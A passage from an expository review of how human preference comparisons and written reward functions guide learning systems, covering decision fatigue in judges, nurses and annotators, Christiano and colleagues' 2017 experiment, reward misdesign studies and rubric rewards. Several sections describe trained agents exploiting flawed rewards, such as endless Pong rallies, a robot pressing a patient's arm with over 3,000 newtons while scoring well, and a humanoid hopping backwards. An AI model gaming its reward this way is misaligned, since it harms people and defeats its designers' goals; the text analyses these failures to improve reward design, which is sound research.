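The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Refusing a request keeps things as they are and seems to take less effort, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and approvals took 7.4.

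This pattern is evidence of fatigue only if the cases at the end of a session were as strong as those at the start. Danziger and colleagues argue that they were, because the order depended mainly on when the lawyers arrived, and the judges took breaks without knowing what the next case would be. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. This difference could explain part of the decline, but not a fall from 65% to almost zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out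 that they did not say whether the remaining decline was as steep.

Glöckner also simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so this judge makes fewer of them late in a session. In his illustration, 36% of all cases were favourable, but 12% of these would fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases would therefore make up about 13% of the cases that fit. The simulated decline in favourable rulings was about as steep as the real one.

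However, Glöckner's percentages imply that case lengths had a standard deviation of about two minutes, whereas Danziger and colleagues recorded about five minutes. With a five-minute standard deviation, the 13% would be about 27%. Planning around breaks can therefore produce a decline without fatigue, but it may not account for all of this one.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings drain a judge's mental resources. This resembles the theory of ego depletion, in which self-control uses up a limited supply of mental energy. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested that theory on 2,142 people. Glöckner reports that the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. The decline in the parole data is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations. A day of hearings may be more draining than a laboratory task, but the size of the gap is a reason to suspect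 that something other than depletion caused most of the decline.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found a fairer comparison in 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the data. In the early afternoon, nurses who had been at work for 6.5 hours on average took calls from the same queue as nurses who had been there for 0.6 hours. If decision fatigue affected the nurses who had worked longer, they should have played safe by rating cases as more urgent, and should have given their own most common rating for each type of complaint more often.

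The tired nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.102. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher, with an interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. The differences between calls before and after breaks were small and in the opposite direction to that predicted. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one.

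That figure overstates the evidence against a small effect. Andersson and colleagues compared "no effect" with a hypothesis that allowed for very large ones, because their prior for the change in urgency had a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from 0 to 4. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the same result would favour a small effect by about 3 to 1. The interval is a better guide, and it suggests that working most of a shift raised urgency ratings by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

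In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues think this increase, which looks like decision fatigue, probably reflects changes in who calls over the day, partly due to clinics' opening hours.

Many of the studies that find effects of fatigue rely on patterns like those in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 262,456 consultations with Australian family doctors. For every 15 patients a doctor had already seen that day, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 8.7% and the odds of prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by 21.9%. This fits decision fatigue if antibiotics are the easy option and statins take more explaining. The researchers also expected opioid and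 benzodiazepine prescribing to rise, but opioid prescribing did not change significantly and benzodiazepine prescribing fell in the main analysis.

Maier and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit. If people with infections tend to get late appointments and people with long-term conditions book early ones, the same pattern would appear without fatigue.

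*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) covers 23 studies, most of which report harmful effects. One, of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, found that accuracy fell as analysts issued more forecasts in a day. The analysts also tended to deal with important firms first, so the later forecasts were about different companies. Another, of 39,157 court cases, found small, inconsistent effects on pretrial release decisions. The review set out to catalogue causes and effects, so the number of studies reporting an effect does not measure how often decision fatigue occurs.

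### Evidence from long series of choices

Choice experiments are a closer match to preference searches. Researchers describe options by their features, ask people to choose between them many times, and estimate how much weight each feature carries. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014) asked 1,799 people to make 15 choices between two lives, each described by its length and state of health. Each block of five pairs came first, second or third for different people, so the late pairs were no harder than the early ones.

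People became less consistent as the session went on. Compared with the first five choices, their sensitivity to differences in utility (the α in the Bradley–Terry formula) was 8% lower in the second five and 13% lower in the last five. Although the variance of the errors rose by a third over the session, an option with an 80% chance of winning at the start would still have a 77% chance at the end.

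The preferences themselves hardly changed. Bansback and colleagues used each block of answers to predict the value of all 3,125 possible health states, and the predictions from the first and last blocks had a correlation of 0.985. A test for changes in the preferences was only just significant. But the experiment may understate the effect of boredom, because the researchers excluded 396 people who finished the survey in under three minutes.

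People also speed up for reasons that have little to do with tiredness. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* reports that in one version of a similar task, the median time fell from 87 seconds for the first choice to 21 for the second and 15 for the twelfth. Nearly all of the drop came after a single choice, which is too soon for fatigue, so people were probably learning how to read the screen.

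Hess, Hensher and Daly tested data from five choice experiments and found no fatigue effects, according to *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of how Swedish shoppers choose beef. The beef study asked each person to make 22 choices. It cites evidence that people learn to make finer distinctions between features as they go, which could offset some of the effect of tiredness.

*Balancing the rota* (Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,449 nurses each chose between two shift patterns 12 times. Letting the modelled preferences vary with where a pair came in the sequence improved the fit by only about 0.1%, though the improvement was statistically significant. The nurses' dislike of losing whole weekends grew during the experiment, while their views on night work and pay stayed fairly steady.

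Growing noise alone can't explain this result, because it would weaken all the estimated preferences. The nurses may have become clearer about what they wanted, or they may have tired and started judging mainly by weekends. Dall'Ora and colleagues could not separate these explanations and add a third, that people may have changed their answers strategically.

*Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* describes a more direct test, in which carers faced the same sequence of four choices twice. More noise in the second round would suggest fatigue, and less would suggest learning. Repeating the choices removes differences in difficulty between the rounds, although people may remember their earlier answers.

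### How a lower threshold distorts the estimates

Suppose an annotator's utility gap between A and B is 1, and the annotator tires halfway through the session. The table compares two ways this could affect their choices. The last two rows show the gap a program would estimate if it assumed the threshold was still 1.

| | Fresh | Tired, lower threshold | Tired, poorer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
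| Threshold, a | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drift, v | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing A | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Mean decision time | 0.76 s | 0.23 s | 0.92 s |
| Gap estimated from choices | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap estimated from the ratio of choices to times | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

With a lower threshold, a preference looks half as strong as it is when estimated from choices alone and twice as strong when estimated from the ratio.

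The second error can change which candidate wins. Suppose the annotator compares B with a reference photo early on, when the gap is 1.5, and C with the same photo after tiring, when the gap is 1. The ratio is 1.5 for B and 2 for C, so the program wrongly recommends C.

A program with enough answers from both halves can correct this by multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root, which cancels the threshold. For the tired answers, this gives √(0.5 × 2) = 1, the true gap. The method doesn't correct for poor attention, which looks exactly like a weaker preference.

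Response times can reveal a lower threshold much sooner than choices can. With 20 answers about this pair from each half of the session, the expected drop in mean response time is about four standard errors, while the expected drop in the share of choices for A is little more than one. But people also speed up as they get used to the task, so the program has to rule out learning as the cause of the faster answers.

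Halving the threshold is an extreme example. If a lower threshold caused the whole change in Bansback and colleagues' experiment, the threshold fell only from 1 to 0.87, and the ratio would overstate preferences late in the session by about 15%.

### Few measurements from searches and annotation

Researchers have made few direct measurements of fatigue in preferential optimisation, interactive evolution or RLHF annotation. Takagi and Pallez's limit of 10 to 20 generations for interactive evolution is a practical estimate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes ways to test whether stress and other working conditions change what RLHF annotators prefer, but does not measure their effect. The paper notes that the available datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload, so other researchers can't easily use them to test for an effect.

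Fatigue would matter most if long shifts pushed all annotators' choices the same way, for example towards shorter responses, because adding more annotators would not average out the effect.

One paper, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), covers fatigue in side-by-side comparisons of responses. It proposes a new form of preference label and tests it against simple choice and a five-point scale. It reports that quality fell less over long sessions with the new labels, and that each comparison took 38.1 seconds with them, against 45.2 with simple choice. But only five people used each method, so differences between the people could explain the result, and the researchers were testing their own proposal.

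Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, kept more detailed records, although their annotators labelled single tweets instead of comparing pairs. Three students classified more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

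Fatigue is one possible cause of the later drop in agreement, but the work lasted about ten weeks, and the later batches overlapped with coursework deadlines and end-of-term preparations. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and comparing notes, which would have inflated the early agreement.

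The students' agreement was stable between the first two batches, when they sped up most, and fell most after their speed had levelled off. Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that two of the students gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which they interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, but this is only slightly longer than the average of about 1.6 that shuffling the final labels at random would give.

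A preference search makes fatigue even harder to measure because it moves from easy pairs to close ones. If the typical utility gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, an annotator with a constant threshold of 1 will choose the better candidate 73% of the time instead of 98%, and will take 0.92 seconds instead of 0.48. These slower, less accurate choices look like tiredness and poorer attention, even though the annotator is no more tired than at the start. The parole study has the same problem with the order of its cases.

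### What to do about long sessions

Repeating early pairs later in the session avoids this problem, especially if the program swaps the positions of the candidates, but detecting a change takes many repeats. In the example with the halved threshold, two answers to the same pair would match 79% of the time when the annotator is fresh and 61% when tired. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 95 repeated pairs from each half of the session. Detecting a change as small as the one Bansback and colleagues found takes well over a thousand. A company with many annotators could collect that many, but someone editing a holiday photo could not.

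The evidence that breaks improve choices is weak. The recovery after meals in the parole study may have come partly from the order of cases, and Andersson and colleagues found no benefit from breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. Breaks are still worth having for the annotator's comfort. The case for limiting very long sessions is slightly stronger. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but this comes from one laboratory study that did not test different session lengths.

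Ending a session too early loses information, because people's answers are still useful when they are tired. With the noise levels in Bansback and colleagues' experiment, an answer about a close pair in the last block carried about 75% as much information as one in the first. All 15 answers were therefore worth about 13 fresh ones, while the first ten were worth nine. A company may be able to replace a tired annotator with a fresh one, though the new person will need time to learn the task. This isn't possible in a search for one person's favourite photo, because only that person can answer.

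Bansback and colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 choices per person are better than five, even when the total number of answers stays the same. But their comparison is biased towards longer sessions. They judged each session length by how closely its results matched those from all 15 choices, which gave an advantage to data that included later choices.

Randomising the order of pairs keeps the answers people give when tired from falling mostly on the same candidates, though it doesn't reduce fatigue. Researchers can do this easily when they choose all the pairs in advance. A preference search can't shuffle its pairs because each one depends on the answers so far, but it can still randomise which candidate goes on the left and mix in a few pairs from earlier in the session.

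The program can also let the noise in its model change over time, so that it gives less weight to noisier answers. This helps little if the program uses only choices and fatigue is mild. At the noise levels in the health-state experiment, weighting all answers equally wastes less than 1% of the information from close pairs, compared with about 10% if sensitivity halves midway through the session. The adjustment matters more when the program uses response times, because a lower threshold then directly distorts the estimated strength of preferences.

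Giving late answers less weight would be a mistake if the person's goal has changed, because the late answers reflect what they want now. The program can check by waiting until the person has rested, then repeating a few of the pairs on which they reversed their choice. If they were only tired, they should tend to go back to their original choices, and if they have changed their mind, they should stick with the new ones. Asking them whether they are still looking for the same thing would be quicker.

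## Comparisons against a written reward function

Suppose an engineer is training a simulated car and cares about speed and crashes. A written reward function for each run could be

reward = w1 × speed − w2 × crashes.

The engineer has to choose the ratio of the weights, w2/w1, which sets how much speed is worth one crash. Pairwise comparisons narrow this ratio down gradually. If the engineer prefers a run at speed 6 with no crash to one at speed 10 with one crash, then 6w1 is greater than 10w1 − w2, so the ratio is above 4. If the engineer also prefers speed 10 with one crash to speed 3 with none, the ratio is below 7.

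Each choice gives one inequality. Writing down w1 = 1 and w2 = 5 settles every possible comparison at once, rightly or wrongly. Those weights fit both answers, but they also give 10 points to a run at speed 20 with two crashes and only 6 points to a run at speed 6 with no crash. An engineer who had never thought about such a run might discover the problem only when the car starts driving that way.

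Asking the engineer to compare those two runs would expose the problem. If the engineer prefers speed 6 with no crash, the ratio must be above 7. That contradicts the earlier answer, so no weights fit all three choices. One answer may have been a mistake. Alternatively, a second crash may matter more to the engineer than the first, in which case the formula needs another term.

| | Written reward function | Pairwise comparisons |
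|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | Which features matter, how to measure them and how to trade them off | Which of two results is better |
| Cost per evaluation | Almost nothing, so a computer can make millions | Seconds or minutes of a person's time |
| Noise | None, since the same result always gets the same score | People often reverse their answers on close pairs |
| Coverage | Every possible result, including ones the writer never considered | The pairs people saw, plus whatever a model infers from them |
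| Ease of inspection | Anyone can read the formula, but its consequences can be hard to foresee | The answers are easy to read, but a neural network fitted to them is not |
| Typical failure | The formula omits or misweights something that matters | The learned score is wrong about results unlike those people compared |

A reward model narrows the gap in cost, but its scores can be wrong in cases nobody checked. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can have a low error on its own data and still lead to very poor behaviour, mainly because training moves the system towards results the data didn't cover. For example, if a car's speed stayed below 10 in every run in the data, the model may have learned that faster is always better, and the car may end up at speed 30.

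### The 2017 experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested how well comparisons could replace a reward function in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Earlier researchers had done this on small problems with features designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, which they hid from the program and used only to measure the results. They also blanked out the score on the Atari screens so that the reward model couldn't read it.

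People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers while the program trained on the model's latest scores, and they added new clips as the program's behaviour changed. Each robot task took 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500. For reference, the researchers also ran the method with simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

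With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all the robot tasks. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which gave the program feedback earlier. The Atari results were more mixed.

| Game | Result compared with training on the game's own score |
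|---|---|
| BeamRider and Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Seaquest | Close in the end with simulated answers, but slower |
| Qbert | Close in the end with simulated answers, but stuck on the first level with people's answers |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal with simulated answers |
| Enduro | Better with people's answers |

In the racing game Enduro, the program rarely overtakes a car by chance, so the game's score gives it little to learn from. People did better than the simulated answers there because they rewarded any progress towards overtaking. They also did better on Ant, a four-legged robot, because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The true reward included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than people's comparisons. In Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing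 for people to judge.

These comparisons with the true reward are only rough, because each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. The experiment also provides little evidence about tacit judgement, because the workers had written instructions for every task. For one robot, they were told to look first at how far its centre moved to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. They were applying a written rule by eye, so the results show that comparisons can convey a known goal to a program, but not that they capture something nobody could write down.

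The backflip is a better example of tacit judgement, because it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for it. Christiano and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* describes this as 900 bits of feedback. The researchers made the comparisons themselves. They had no true reward to check against, so they judged success by watching the robot.

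The reward model made the method affordable. In the Atari games, the clips people compared covered about half a percent of the 50 million steps of play. Comparing all the play in pairs, at four seconds a pair, would have taken about 1,100 hours. Even with the reward model, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling cost more than computing, at about $36 for five hours at the US minimum wage compared with $25.

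They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Selecting the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most sometimes did worse than selecting pairs at random. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on the true scores of the same clips. The scores varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict.

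### Whether learning from preferences is harder in theory

Anyone who knows the rewards of two runs can work out which is better, but knowing which is better doesn't reveal the rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked how much harder this makes learning. Their method connects an ordinary reinforcement learning program to a person through an interface, which works as follows:

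1. The program completes a run and needs a reward for it.
2. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they nearly agree on how much better this run is than a fixed reference run, it returns that difference as the reward.
3. If they disagree, the person compares the run with the reference many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward and removes the functions that no longer fit.

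Wang and colleagues proved that the program then needs no more runs than it would with the true rewards, so learning from preferences adds only the human work of answering comparisons. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function might be and how accurate the result has to be, but not on how many runs the program makes.

The guaranteed limit on the number of comparisons can be large because it grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of choosing the better run. If the largest utility gap is 3, α is 0.045. If the largest gap is 5, α is 0.0066, which makes the limit about 46 times higher. The reference run makes this worse because it comes from random behaviour. Once the program has learned something, its runs will beat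 the reference almost every time, and such one-sided comparisons provide little information. Preferential searches avoid this by comparing new candidates with the current favourite.

The proof also assumes that repeated answers about the same pair are independent, which is more realistic for a simulated annotator than for a person, who may remember their earlier answer.

Two further results show when preferences are not enough, however many answers people give. In the first, the annotator never makes mistakes, so the answers give only the order of the outcomes. They can't show whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst.

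The same problem arises if the curve that converts utility gaps into choice probabilities is unknown. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the gaps are about 1, 2 and 3, but a different curve could produce the same percentages from gaps of 1, 3 and 4. Giving A 70% of the time and C otherwise is better than always giving B under Bradley–Terry, by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, but worse under the other curve, by 0.2. A written reward avoids this problem because it specifies the sizes of the gaps, though the writer may have got them wrong.

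### How experts get written rewards wrong

People rarely write a reward function correctly the first time. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. They usually started with a weighted sum like the one for the simulated car, then changed the weights or features until the trained system behaved acceptably.

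Booth and colleagues watched 30 people write reward functions for an hour each. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature had to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have given 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. That reward matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the creature.

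Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed in at least one layout of the grid, meaning that the highest-reward behaviour was not the best one for the task. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking of the four states looks reasonable, but the program adds up the points over all 200 steps, and the creature scored highest by staying at the water and drinking without ever eating, which earned up to 60 points.

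This was a common mistake. Of the 30 participants, 83% talked about how good each state was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. Comparing whole runs might avoid this mistake, because a person who sees the creature drink for 200 steps doesn't have to add anything up. But the study had no group that gave comparisons, so it doesn't show that these people would have done better that way.

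Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. They tested 5,196 reward functions with two values of the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The two resulting rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07), and one reward function did several times better with the lower value than with the higher. It is therefore hard to judge a reward function by reading it without knowing which algorithm will use it.

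They report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward function to an algorithm, but they define overfitting generously. The figure counts anyone who had tried a reward function that beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training rounds, or only four steps out of 200 per round. In one of the much clearer cases, a participant dropped a reward function that gave about 28 steps without hunger per round with one algorithm, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

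### Checking a formula against choices

Comparisons can also test a reward function that someone has already written. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, measures how often a reward function ranks pairs of runs as a person does. Without ties, it is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs.

It is 1 when the formula agrees with every choice, −1 when it disagrees with every choice and about 0 for a formula that ranks runs at random. In the driving example, weights of 1 and 5 agree with two of the engineer's three choices, which gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The calculation takes almost no time because it requires no training.

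In the 2025 study, 11 people chose between ready-made reward functions for the hungry and thirsty creature. Seeing the coefficient increased their success in picking a good one by 41%, and 82% preferred having it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, and the participants could watch 15 of those pairs.

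All eleven people saw the total reward that their current weights gave to each run, so they could check which of the expert's choices the formula matched. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained new programs on each person's final weights.

| | With the coefficient (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of landings on the pad | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
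| Average number of weight changes | 44 | 50 |

People with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. With five people, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 are possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. The study is encouraging, but one or two different participants could have changed the result. It also assumes that the expert's choices are right, and a formula that matched the expert's mistakes would get a high coefficient too.

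Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models on people's preferences instead of tuning rewards by hand. They compared the usual Bradley–Terry loss with Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise directly. Soft-TAC largely ignores pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the person's choice, because that choice may be a mistake. The table also shows results from training on each task's written reward.

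| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Bradley–Terry loss | Supplied reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hopper, final score | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Reacher, final score (nearer 0 is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |

The differences between the two learned versions were not statistically significant, but the supplied formula did much better than either. In Hopper and Reacher, this is partly because the formula was also the measure of success, and the annotators may have wanted something slightly different. Lunar Lander is a fairer test because a successful landing can be judged independently of the reward used in training. There, 148 comparisons gave better weights than most people found without the coefficient, but worse weights than the game's designers wrote.

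Christiano and colleagues had nearly matched the true reward on Hopper and Reacher with 700 comparisons. One likely reason for the difference is that Christiano's team kept collecting new comparisons during training, whereas Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed set, which for these two tasks they had converted from ratings.

Comparisons can also set a single weight in an otherwise hand-written formula. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues learned only the weight on progress along the track in the existing reward function. Soft-TAC raised that weight from 1 to 7 and cut the average lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. The Bradley–Terry loss lowered the weight to 0.5 and gave an average of 277.7 seconds, because a few pairs that the formula ranked wrongly cancelled out the rest. The 1,429 preferences came from recorded lap times, not from people, so this shows that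 setting the weight this way works when the preferences are reliable.

### Comparing the results of generated formulas

Language models can now write reward functions as well. This changes the role of comparisons, because a program can produce many formulas and someone then has to pick the best. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built such a system. Its instructions were to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Each search went through four rounds of the following steps:

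1. A language model writes ten reward functions.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier comparisons, according to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.
3. The system trains a driver on each of the five.
4. A second model, which can read images as well as text, compares all ten pairs of drivers using video and driving data. A Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best driver and writes comments, which the language model uses in the next round.

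The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, a driver that can beat top human players. Experts had refined its reward function over a long period. A new driver counted as valid if it spent no more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five versions of GT Sophy.

| Version of the system | Valid drivers | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, so no comparisons | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
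| Full system, but with a model's comments instead of a person's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The written comments made the clearest difference. A gap between 10 and 3 valid drivers is very unlikely to be chance, but a gap between 10 and 8 could easily be. All the comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the game well, so another person's might have helped less. Too few drivers were better than GT Sophy in any version to rank the versions by that number.

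The model's comparisons were reasonably good. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of pairs, and those people agreed with each other on 79%. When it had only video, as the people did, its agreement with them fell to 63%. The models in the study are now well out of date, and newer ones may judge video better. The filter probably contributed little, because a whole search produced only 40 comparisons. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 to predict which reward functions would produce good drivers.

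Forty comparisons is still very few next to the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game. The language model could already write plausible formulas for racing, so the comparisons were needed only to choose between them. The method needed more computation instead, because each formula required training a new driver.

Many similar systems choose between reward formulas using a benchmark's own score, which is usually another written formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested six published methods on simulated robots and found that this score can be high even when a robot behaves badly. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and got at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The score did not properly account for force. For a humanoid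 robot that was supposed to walk or crawl, the researchers wrote simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

People might have rejected the hopping and rocking at a glance. When two of the researchers rated videos of the robots, they gave the humanoid's movement the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. People might have missed the pressure on the arm, since force is hard to see on video. The researchers' ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple jobs such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 on the tasks with patients. These figures are only a rough guide because there were just two raters, both involved in the project.

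### Checkable rewards and rubrics for language models

After a language model had learned to imitate text, the rest of its training used to rely mainly on preferences. Much of that later training now uses written criteria. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current range of methods, which the table summarises.

| What the response needs | Common source of reward | Main weakness |
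|---|---|---|
| A correct answer in mathematics, or working code | A reference answer or a set of tests | Many tasks have no such check |
| An exact length, format or required phrase | A short program that checks it | Nonsense of the right length also passes |
| Particular content, such as the right warnings in medical advice | A rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a language model applies | Meeting each criterion doesn't guarantee a good response overall |
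| Good tone, style and overall usefulness | A reward model fitted to preferences, or an overall score from a language model | The criteria stay hidden, so errors are hard to find |

Rewards based on reference answers or tests are usually called verifiable or checkable rewards. They have the main advantages of a written reward function, since they take little compute, give repeatable results and are easy to inspect. A rubric is a compromise because its criteria are explicit but a model has to judge whether a response meets them, so the scores are noisier and take more compute. Weng and colleagues cite recent reports from developers including DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics and checking programs, while preferences remain useful for qualities that are hard to list.

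Their own method combines three scores, each between 0 and 1. A language model writes a rubric for every prompt before training, and another model extracts any exact requirements and writes small programs to check them. During training, a model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately scores the whole response out of 10.

Suppose the prompt asks for a 100-word description of a bicycle that mentions its price. The rubric has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1. The response meets the first, partly meets the second for half credit, and misses the third, so its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67. The response mentions the price but is 130 words long, so it passes one of two checks and scores 0.5. The overall score is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Weighting the three scores equally gives a reward of about 0.66.

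The weights in this formula, like those in the driving example, are a matter of judgement. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the overall score during training because they expected specific criteria to matter more as responses improved, but they did not test other schedules.

To test which parts of the reward mattered, they trained the same small language model in several ways. One version used Skywork, a ready-made reward model fitted to preferences. The first two columns measure how well the model follows precise instructions, and the third measures writing.

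| Source of reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and checking programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The preference-based reward model did about as well as the combined reward on writing but worse on following exact instructions. It slightly lowered the IFEval score, while the combined reward raised it by 12 points. This fits current training practice, in which programs check what they can and preferences cover general quality.

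The test isn't entirely fair to preferences. Skywork has eight billion parameters, while the model that applied the rubrics has 35 billion, and GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. Nobody collected new comparisons for these prompts or updated Skywork during training, although Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh comparisons mattered. The models that wrote and applied the rubrics had probably learned from human preferences, so the combined reward isn't free of preferences either.

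## What comparisons can steer a search towards, and where steering stops

A comparison only ranks the candidates a person sees. If both photos in a pair are too dark, the answer shows which one is less dark. The generator, which produces the candidates, therefore limits what one round of comparisons can achieve. If a photo editor can adjust only brightness and contrast, no series of choices will remove a green tint.

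Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise In the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, asked people to steer a news summarisation program whose four settings controlled things like summary length and how much the wording varied. Ou (2023), in *The Intelligence in the Loop*, a doctoral thesis covering the same study, shows four of the program's summaries of a football report. One puts Real Madrid two points clear of Real, and another puts Real two points behind Real Madrid. If every setting produces mistakes like these, choosing the best setting won't remove them.

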